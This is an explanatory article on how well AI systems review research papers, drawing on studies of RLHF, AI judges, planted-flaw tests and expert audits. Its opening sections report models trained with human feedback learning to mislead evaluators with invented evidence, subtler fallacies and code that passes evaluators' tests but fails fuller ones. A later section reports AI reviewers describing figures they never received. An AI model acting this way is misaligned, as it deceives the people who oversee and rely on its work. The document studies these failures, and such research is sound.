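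*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and several kinds of misleading language. On a benchmark called Marketplace, unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) by 57.8%. The increases were much smaller on two other benchmarks, between about 4% and 10%, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

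### Does it make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in two tasks. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

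The question-answering task used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages and one that imitated the general preferences of users on a website that compares chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in outputs that evaluators accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
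|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the post-RLHF outputs. They used their full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

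RLHF made errors in the outputs harder to see. Before RLHF, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, the invented evidence was more believable and the fallacies were subtler. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

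Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reply for the ICLR conference's blog track, that faults in the training setup caused much of this. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them off after a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they had no basis for scoring correctness. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

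They then fixed the setup that used general preferences by switching to a newer model, giving both it and the reward model the full passage, and having the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with staying near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full passage.

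The reply weakens the original result without overturning it. Chandna and colleagues did not fix the setting in which acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although its reward model also lacked the passage, and they did not repeat the study with people. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. In the programming setting, the code cut off about a third of the prompts. The forum version of the reply, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, concedes that it would be somewhat surprising if such faults explained most of the effect there. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how often standard training produces that outcome.

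Members of the original team defend both choices in a response included in the forum version. They argue that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer. A careful developer would still want to avoid both problems. But a reward model that is given an argument without the passage is in much the same position as an editor who reads a review without reading the paper, so the flawed setup may be closer to how people rate feedback than to good training practice.

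Results on both sides suggest the danger depends on how well the reward reflects correctness. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness itself, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Establishing whether criticism of a research paper is correct takes a lot of work, and developers may be tempted to use the opinion of someone who has not checked as the reward instead. None of these experiments trained a model to write reviews, so they show an incentive that could affect AI feedback but don't measure how much it has done so.

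### AI judges and surface features

Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers to short questions and made them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

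The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Among the reward models, disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people liked lists too, and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The vagueness result is the most worrying for feedback. On those questions, which were about language-processing research, the models tended to favour answers that touched on many aspects without being specific about any, and a review could easily have the same fault.

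People in this experiment slightly disliked the exaggerated features overall, whereas the NeurIPS evaluators rewarded padding. One likely reason is that the people in this experiment saw both versions together, which makes padding easy to spot. An author who receives a single AI review has nothing to compare it with.

Newer results from rubric-based grading suggest that clear marking criteria may reduce the problem. But the graded answers were only a few sentences long and had an agreed list of required points. No such list exists for the flaws in a new research paper.

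### Rhetoric and AI reviewers

AI reviewers can also respond to how authors present their work. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each rewrite increased or decreased one feature of the writing, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and scientific meaning. Five AI reviewers then scored the papers. The table shows the average change in overall score from the original paper.

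| Feature of the writing | Pushed up | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence of claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Complex vocabulary made almost no difference. The reviewers responded more to how strongly a paper presented its claims and evidence. That is harder to dismiss as superficial, since drawing attention to an important comparison can be good writing. But the comparison was already in the original paper, so a reviewer who had read it carefully should have had less reason to change the score.

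The average effects are modest but vary widely between reviewers. Reducing a feature lowered scores by about a third of a point with Claude Sonnet 5 and had no average effect with GPT-5.5. Stricter instructions lowered scores by 1.36 points overall but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Rewriting also tended to raise the scores of low-scoring papers and lower those of high-scoring ones, whatever its purpose. Automatic checks covered features such as citations, code and equations but could not guarantee that every sentence kept its meaning, so changes in content may explain some of the differences.

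### A preference for AI-written text

In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), AI reviewers scored 100 human-written ICLR papers and papers that an AI system had written on the same topics. The AI-written paper won 66% of the paired comparisons and the human one 26%, with the rest tied. 78% of the AI-written papers met the study's acceptance threshold, compared with 49% of the human ones. The main reviewer was DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern.

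Style seems to account for part of this. When a language model rephrased 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Earlier research had found that language models tend to prefer their own responses, and a bias towards familiar writing would explain both results. Length does not explain the preference, because the AI-written papers were shorter than the human ones, and *MMReview* (2025) found that AI reviewers tended to give longer manuscripts higher scores, out of line with human reviewers.

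The same bias could distort comparisons of feedback if an AI judge scores an AI review higher for sounding like its own writing. These experiments tested papers, so the size of any such effect on reviews is unknown.

Human judges did not share the AI reviewers' preference. For the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. Those pairs were the most likely to reveal a disagreement, so the figures don't describe all 100 pairs. A more basic weakness of the AI-written papers was that the system that wrote them had predicted the results of its experiments, without running them, to save time.

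## Tests with a known right answer: planted flaws and settled judgments

Researchers test whether an AI reviewer finds the flaws that matter by planting errors in a paper or by comparing the AI's verdicts with those that experts or journals have already reached. People's ratings of a review can't show whether it found those flaws.

### How a planted-flaw test works

In the usual design, researchers insert an error into a real paper, ask the AI for a review, and check, often with an AI judge, whether any comment identifies the error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples from machine-learning papers. A "2.25× speed-up" became a 2.5× speed-up, while the results section kept the original number. A claim that a method performed "comparably" to earlier ones became a claim that it surpassed them all. In another paper, a statement that the training and test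 data did not overlap was changed to say that they were the same data, which would let a system score well by memorising the answers.

The difficulty of a planted-error test depends on which errors the researcher chooses. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the test could not separate the systems, so the final version also used deletions. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed, and the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The best system on the final version, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors. That figure depends partly on Litvak's choices, so it does not estimate the share of errors GPT-5.5 would find in ordinary papers.

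False alarms are harder to count, because an unaltered paper may contain real errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and ran twelve reviewing systems on them. They also ran the systems on unaltered copies and assessed the flags. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered copies were clearly false. Most of the false alarms were comments on mathematics.

### Harsh reviews that miss the flaw

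In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models each review the same 200 articles, published that year in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, but the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

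A harsh review can still miss an article's serious flaw. A model can recommend major revision by asking for a larger sample, a better comparison group or a longer discussion of limitations, and these requests fit almost any article. If it recommends major revision every time, its verdict on a seriously flawed article will be right even when it didn't notice the flaw. An editor learns nothing from that verdict, because sound articles receive it just as often.

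The author may be worse off than the editor. Suppose a model recommends major revision for 100 flawed articles but identifies the flaw in only 17. The other 83 authors receive a list of changes that omits their most serious problem. After spending weeks making every change, they may be more confident in the article than they were before the review, even though it still has the flaw.

Readers can easily mistake harshness for rigour, because a demanding review, like a long one, used to be a sign of close reading. Harshness probably impresses editors more than authors, since in Goldberg and colleagues' NeurIPS data only authors strongly preferred favourable reviews. This is an inference, because planted-flaw tests measure what the AI finds, not how readers react to it.

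Hamroun describes the models as having low specificity, since the articles had already passed editorial review. This is a little harsh, because articles in leading journals contain real flaws, and a request for more work is not the same as a false report of an error. The disagreement between the models is a more serious problem. If 60% of the articles needed major revision, the model that recommended it 17.5% of the time was wrong about at least 42% of the articles, and the model that always recommended it was wrong about 40%. No assumed share brings both error rates below 41%.

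### Why scores range from under 1% to 96%

Other tests have produced much lower and much higher scores. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) examined 1,445 AI reviews of papers in which a figure was known to contradict another part of the paper. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in programs that estimate patients' medical risks.

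| Test | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in ten psychology papers | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |
| Hamroun | One in each of 200 journal articles | 17.0% to 60.5%, depending on the model |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 145 in machine-learning papers | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an instruction to verify |
| *When Figures Disagree with Text* | Figures that contradict the paper | 15.3% for the best model, 0.83% for the other five combined |
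| *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models* | One in each of 24 risk models | 96% of 72 runs |

The tests used different models, but the task seems to matter at least as much as the model. In the clinical audit, the language model had a narrow task and could test each risk model with queries. It missed only one of the 24 flaws, the smallest of the reversed effects. Its reports listed a median of four problems, and the planted flaw ranked first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. However, a fixed script with no language model found all 24 flaws, so defining what to look for had already removed much of the difficulty.

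In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, telling two open models to verify the paper's claims nearly doubled the share of errors they found, though they still missed more than three-quarters. An author who asks only for "a review" doesn't give the model that instruction. About half of the reviews based on a paper's text alone described figures the models had never received. An author could easily take such a description as proof of close reading.

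Errors are also harder to find when a reviewer has to compare distant parts of a paper. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates errors visible within one section from those that require reasoning across sections. They argue that AI reviews can be fluent but lack rigour when the problems are subtle and spread out.

The figure test shows how such a miss can look like thoroughness. Five of the six models mentioned the flawed element in 55.4% of their reviews but diagnosed the contradiction in only 0.83%. Most of the near misses did not report any conflict between parts of the paper. An author checking whether a review covered the figure would often find that it did, and might conclude that the figure was fine. The diagnoses were marked using a rubric, without a human judge, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but marking errors could not easily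 explain such a large gap.

Some systems find more errors partly by writing more comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers, about 70 per paper, and found 66 errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52. Nobody knows how many of the extra comments were correct, because experts would have to check them one by one. If most were wrong or trivial, an author could miss the important criticism among them, and it would still count as found.

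Different systems also miss different errors. Litvak's general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best single model, and two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. Price was a poor guide to how many errors a system found. One of the commercial tools, Refine.ink, found 57 at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper. Litvak also cites a study by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago that planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best configuration in that study found 71.6%, almost the same as GPT-5.5 in psychology.

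### How human reviewers do

Human reviewers miss many planted errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts a trial in which 203 reviewers found only about a third of the major errors in a fictitious manuscript from William Baxt and colleagues (1998). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes a later experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify certain flaws.

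The 1-in-79 result comes from a second-hand summary that omits what the flaw was and how many papers were involved. If all 79 reviews concerned one well-hidden flaw, the low score may be due more to how well it was hidden than to the reviewers' ability. The gap between about 1% and about 33% suggests that human scores, like AI scores, depend heavily on the test. Comparing GPT-5.5's 71% with either figure therefore doesn't show that it is twice or fifty times as good as a person.

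A fair comparison of people and models gives both the same errors to find. Brian and colleagues (2026) did this by planting errors in clinical trial reports and checking who found more. Li, who prefers human review, discusses their preprint and accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects that the exercise has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. Earlier, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) judged a language model's rate of finding errors comparable to that of human reviewers in previous experiments. Several of those experiments had found that flawed papers often got past reviewers.

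Journal and conference reviewers also do more than look for errors. They may decide early that a paper is unimportant and stop checking its details. In a planted-flaw test, this counts as a miss, even if the reviewer gave the editor good advice.

### Judging importance

Researchers can't plant an error to test whether a model recognises important work, so they use judgments that people have already made. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a 5-point scale and felt strongly confident about.

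Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human performance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts, and the best of 20 random guessers would typically reach about 60%. Baig and colleagues tested nearly 20 models, so Fable 5's score could be mostly luck. However, its score rose with more reasoning effort in two versions of the test, from 48% to 60% and from 46% to 58%, which is one reason to think it wasn't.

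None of the other models, Claude Opus 5 among them, scored clearly better than guessing.

The models' mistakes came partly from surface features. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which is much easier to judge than whether the research is worth doing. Their instructions told them not to focus on fit to the question, but their explanations relied on it in 42% of comparisons between proposals written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

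The human figure of 77% applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before the discussions, and without any filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The test therefore shows that models miss distinctions that are clear to experts, but not that experts are better at close calls, where they often disagree. A LessWrong commenter estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve both the human and model scores.

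Journal decisions are another set of settled judgments. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess papers presented at two sets of finance meetings in 2024. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published in one of the top three finance journals within two years, after controlling for the authors' reputation. The model's ratings of correctness and exposition helped predict publication, but its ratings of the papers' contribution did not. GPT-5's ratings showed the same split between correctness and contribution.

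This result is more favourable to AI reviewers than TASTE's, but publication is a coarse measure of quality. Exposition is also a surface quality, so if editors and models both favour well-written papers, a model can predict editors' decisions partly because it has the same bias.

An AI reviewer may find real faults and still direct attention to the wrong ones. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) contrasts two criticisms of machine-learning papers. A human reviewer questioned whether a method would converge (settle on an answer) because of how it computed an average. An AI reviewer noticed that an equation and the appendix used different weights. Both may be right, and the second could help the authors fix a mistake, but a method that doesn't converge is a much bigger problem.

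### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error is usually easier to find than a real one. When researchers change one sentence, the rest of the paper still reflects the original, so a reviewer can catch the error by noticing a contradiction. An author who misunderstands a method may repeat the mistake consistently in the abstract, analysis and conclusion, and finding it then takes knowledge of the subject. High scores on altered numbers and reversed statements may therefore overstate how well a model would find an author's own misunderstandings.

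Some planted errors may be too hard to find, or too trivial for a sensible reviewer to mention. No one knows how common each type of error is in real papers. Litvak spread the 100 errors across 62 types, but the types that AI misses might be the most common or the most serious.

Litvak considers estimating the real mix from what AI finds. If a system catches only 10% of one type, each error of that type that it finds in real papers would stand for about ten:

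estimated number of errors = number found ÷ share of that type the system finds.

The method fails for any type of error that no system can find, because both numbers are then zero. These errors are also the most likely to leave an author with false confidence.

Real errors can be studied directly in mathematics, since a single counterexample proves a general statement false. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026. About 6% had a major error, which required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had an error with a simple repair. These figures count only the errors the search found, so they are minimums and don't measure the search's sensitivity.

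Of 137 preprints from August and September, two (1.5%) had a major error. The size of the fall is uncertain with so few cases, but Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

That habit improves papers, but it can make a later AI review less useful. In the earlier illustration, an AI that finds 40% of flaws would catch 120 of the 300 flawed manuscripts. Suppose the authors fix those flaws and submit, and an editor then runs the same AI on the 180 manuscripts that are still flawed. An editor who treats this as a fresh check would expect it to catch 40% of them, or 72. It may catch almost none, since when Litvak ran the same models three times, the extra runs found no additional errors.

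## Expert audits of individual criticisms

An overall score for a review averages over criticisms that may differ widely in quality. One comment might expose a fatal flaw while the next misreads a table, so two reviews with the same score can differ greatly in how useful they are to an author. Comparing an AI reviewer's verdicts with human ones has the same weakness, because the AI could match the verdicts and still give bad reasons for them. Human verdicts are also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

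Some researchers split reviews into separate criticisms and judge each one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Jiangshu Du and colleagues did this sentence by sentence. They found that even the best models wrote more flawed or unhelpful sentences than human reviewers. A 2026 audit of newer models had more favourable results.

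### How 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items from human and AI reviews of papers in their own fields. The 82 papers were published in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The human reviews were the journals' first-round reports. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were given each manuscript as it stood before review. They could open supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

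The scientists answered up to three questions about each item:

- Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as a no.
- If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or too trivial to belong in the review?
- If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

The researchers called an item "fully positive" if it was correct, well supported and in the top category for significance. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper. The table shows averages across papers.

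| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms were rated fully positive. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), while the smaller leads of Claude and Gemini could be. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear. If such errors were independent, a review with four criticisms would contain at least one error about 45% of the time.

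GPT-5.2's lead comes mainly from significance. The scientists put 68% of its correct items in the top category, compared with 53% of the top-rated human reviewers' correct items. The instructions probably contributed to this, because the prompt limited the AI reviewers to five items and told them to report only significant problems, whereas the journals' reviewers had no such limit and averaged about nine items. A reviewer restricted to its five most serious points has no room for typos, which should raise its average significance, although the researchers describe the limit as a stricter test for the AI.

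The limit also reduced the total amount of good criticism. The top-rated human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings, and GPT-5.2 received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of papers.

The scientists knew which reviews came from AI. The AI items had labelled claims, quotations and comments, while each human item was a plain paragraph. The layout may have raised the AI reviewers' ratings for evidence, and knowing the source may have raised or lowered them.

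### How far the scientists agreed

Two scientists independently rated the 908 items for 27 of the papers. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of items and on evidence for 88.0%, but they agreed on significance, the quality that gave GPT-5.2 its lead, for only 59.9%.

The agreement on correctness is also less impressive than it looks, because two people who call most items correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

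κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement on correctness expected by chance was about 80%, which gives a kappa of 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, so the researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82. The two figures are compatible because the scientists agreed that most criticisms were correct but agreed much less about which ones were wrong.

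That matters for false confidence because a reader needs to identify the wrong criticisms. The specialists spent about three hours on each paper, and an editor with less time and less knowledge of the subject would probably do worse.

### Well-formed criticisms that are wrong

The scientists could also comment on each item. The researchers sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types, five of which made up almost three-quarters of the total:

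- ignoring what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- making harsh, irrelevant or unrealistic demands (46)
- reporting something as missing when it is in the paper (37)
- repeating the other AI reviewers' points (28)
- being vague or wordy, or recommending nothing specific (24).

Rarer problems included misunderstanding technical terms (13), relying on evidence published after the manuscript (9), and misquoting the paper or inventing a quotation (5).

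Some of the clearest errors are claims that a paper lacks something it contains. Claude Opus 4.5 made this error when it reviewed a paper that projected future air pollution in China from the output of global climate models. Claude objected that these models are known to underestimate fine-particle pollution in East Asia and that the authors had not corrected for this bias. It quoted a sentence from the paper and explained how the bias could affect the projections. But the expert pointed out that lines 489 to 496 of the manuscript describe an equation that adjusts the models' output to match measured pollution.

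An editor who knew about climate models would find this criticism especially convincing, because the bias is real. Squires's tool made the same kind of mistake when it warned of a danger that exists in Swift but was absent from the code. Gemini reported that an MRI paper did not describe its imaging methods, which were there but had no subheading. The researchers blame such errors on limited memory, because the AI reviewers summarised earlier material when they had read too much to keep in full. An editor has to search the manuscript to reject criticisms that its author can reject at once.

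AI reviewers that ignore a field's norms usually make a different kind of error, getting the facts right but overstating the problem. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them. Claude called the models in an ecology paper weakly predictive because the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation, but the expert replied that 36% was impressive for ecology.

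Not all of these comments count against the AI, because a field's norms can be poor. One expert conceded that the practice Gemini had criticised was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. Another dismissed a statistical objection, saying that machine-learning researchers no longer care much about statistical rigour. An outsider applying general standards may be right in such cases, even if the criticism annoys a specialist.

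Authors report similar problems. Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, surveyed authors at two computer science venues who had received a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Of 56 respondents, 83.9% found the AI review useful, although about two-thirds reported at least one inaccuracy. Most inaccuracies were minor, but 16.1% of respondents reported comments that were clearly wrong, misleading or irrelevant. Some said the AI had judged short competition reports as if they were full research articles. Only about a third of the invited authors responded, and they may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

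The AI reviewers' best criticisms in the expert audit were as detailed as their worst. One paper described a wireless health patch that took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini found a half-second pause in the main loop of the paper's code, which would limit the patch to about two readings a second. The expert commented that a human reviewer would not have looked there, and that the paper's core data were wrong if the code was right. This criticism and the false one about air pollution both came with a specific claim, a quotation and a technical explanation, so a reader could tell which was right only by checking the work.

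### When AI reviewers agree

The researchers measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism by comparing each item with every item from the other reviewers of the same paper. They used GPT-5.4 to classify whether two items contained the same criticism of the same part of the paper, then corrected the results for its error rate on 164 pairs they had labelled by hand. Items from two different AI models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for items from two humans.

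That roughly sixfold gap is partly due to the AI reviews being shorter. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match (25%), but if they make the same nine points, only 9 of 81 match (11%). A rough adjustment for length suggests that each item in an AI review averaged about 0.9 matches in another AI review, while each item in a human review averaged about 0.3 in another human review. AI reviewers would then still overlap about three times as much as humans.

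Agreement between AI reviewers is weaker confirmation when they make the same mistakes. In a made-up example, one reviewer makes 100 criticisms, 85 of them correct, and a second repeats 40% of the correct ones. If the second reviewer makes different mistakes and repeats only 4% of the wrong ones, about 98% of the shared criticisms are correct. If it makes the same mistakes and repeats 40% of the wrong ones too, only 85% of the shared criticisms are correct, the same rate as before the second review. The three models came from rival companies, but they worked from the same prompt and probably learned from much of the same text.

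AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made were correct 84.4% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But the shared criticisms were more often highly significant (63.5% compared with 57.6%).

Overlap among AI reviews also leaves less room for other concerns. All three AI reviewers of a paper on NequIP, a model for simulating atoms, criticized its comparison with a rival model trained on 1,000 times as much data. Claude and Gemini both recommended testing the rival with less training data, while GPT-5.2 suggested that the training and test data might be too similar. The expert considered the three points much the same and noted that the AI reviews together omitted many substantial points raised by a human reviewer. An editor who saw all three reviews agree on one concern could fail to notice what they had missed.

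If several reviewers have consulted AI models, an editor may unknowingly receive overlapping AI criticism. Venues differ on whether reviewers may use these models. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
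| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

AI conferences that allow some use of AI mainly permit help with language, which can make careless reviews read as smoothly as careful ones. The partial policies at medical journals mostly protect confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts. Some venues require reviewers to disclose their use of AI, but an editor can't tell from disclosure alone whether the reviewer checked the AI's comments.

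### Length and coverage

Fichtl and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 *Nature Communications* manuscripts, in the versions the human reviewers had seen. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, although its prompt set a maximum of 2,000.

GPT-5 also scored the ICLR papers more generously than human reviewers did, with an average of 6.8 compared with 4.3. Parts of the prompt referred to NeurIPS, so a difference in scoring scales may explain some of the gap. GPT-5's scores correlated moderately with human judgments (0.62), but they separated accepted from rejected papers by only 0.87 points, compared with 1.53 for human scores. Llama and Qwen gave average scores of about 7.9 and barely distinguished the two groups.

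To measure coverage, the researchers had GPT-5.5 split the human reviews into concerns and classify each by seriousness. GPT-5's reviews raised more of the serious concerns than the minor ones, with 46% of the essential concerns, 34% of those that would substantially improve the paper and 12% of the minor ones. Human reviewers also missed many of each other's concerns. On the ICLR papers, one human review covered 27% of the weaknesses that the other humans had raised, and GPT-5's covered 52%.

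GPT-5 achieved this partly by making many more points, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for humans. The researchers adjusted for this difference. If a paper's human reviewers raised eight weaknesses each on average, for example, the researchers calculated the average coverage of every possible set of eight from the AI's list. GPT-5's advantage then largely disappeared. Its extra coverage came from raising more concerns rather than choosing them better, though it is still useful to an author willing to check dozens of comments. The adjustment may be slightly unfair to an AI that lists its most serious points first, because it gives every set equal weight.

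Coverage figures also depend on what counts as the same concern. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers with 11,000 reviews by five AI models. On the 2025 papers, it found that GPT-5 raised 93% of the weaknesses that humans had noted, and that the five models averaged 79%. These figures are far above the 52% in Fichtl and colleagues' study, although both studies tested GPT-5 on machine-learning papers. One likely reason is that Żurawicki and colleagues matched concerns using a small model, Gemma 3 12B, while Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and told it to reject vague similarities.

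In the expert audit in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a single AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper as 64% of a human reviewer's items, but made the same criticism as only 27% of them. For all three AI reviewers together, the figures were 83% and 46%. An author who saw comments on almost every part of a paper might think the AI had covered nearly everything a human would raise, when it had made fewer than half of the same criticisms.

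The same researchers used their ratings to build PeerReview Bench, an automated test based on 78 of the papers. It measures precision, the share of an AI reviewer's items that are fully positive, and recall, the share of the humans' fully positive items that the AI also raises. GPT-5.4 scored 93.8% for precision but only 26.6% for recall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5% and 39.0%. An author who checked only GPT-5.4's comments would not learn that it had missed almost three-quarters of the good human criticisms. Allowing GPT-5.4 up to 15 items instead of 5 increased its recall to 42.3% with no loss of precision, so the limit caused some of the omissions.

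### Signs of close reading

The number of references to particular figures or equations in an AI review may reflect the model's instructions more than how well it read the paper, even though such references suggest close reading. In the ICLR reviews that Fichtl and colleagues studied, GPT-5 made about 113 numbered references to figures, tables, sections and equations per review, while humans made about 1.3. In *PRAIB*, the same version of GPT-5 averaged 2.5 references per review, and humans averaged 2.3. The prompts are a more likely explanation for the difference than the studies' slightly different counting methods, since Fichtl and colleagues had told the models to cite evidence such as figure and section names.

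References can still help a reader check a comment, but a review can cite the right figure and misinterpret it. Żurawicki and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of references in a review and another model's rating of it (0.39 for AI reviews and 0.30 for human ones).

GPT-5 also discussed mathematics more often than humans did, in 75.8% of reviews against 42.7%. When the human reviewer had not discussed it, GPT-5 usually still did, which may show greater diligence or just a habit of commenting on equations. The researchers did not measure whether the comments on mathematics were right. In the planted-error study by Zubeldia and colleagues, most of the false alarms were comments on mathematics.

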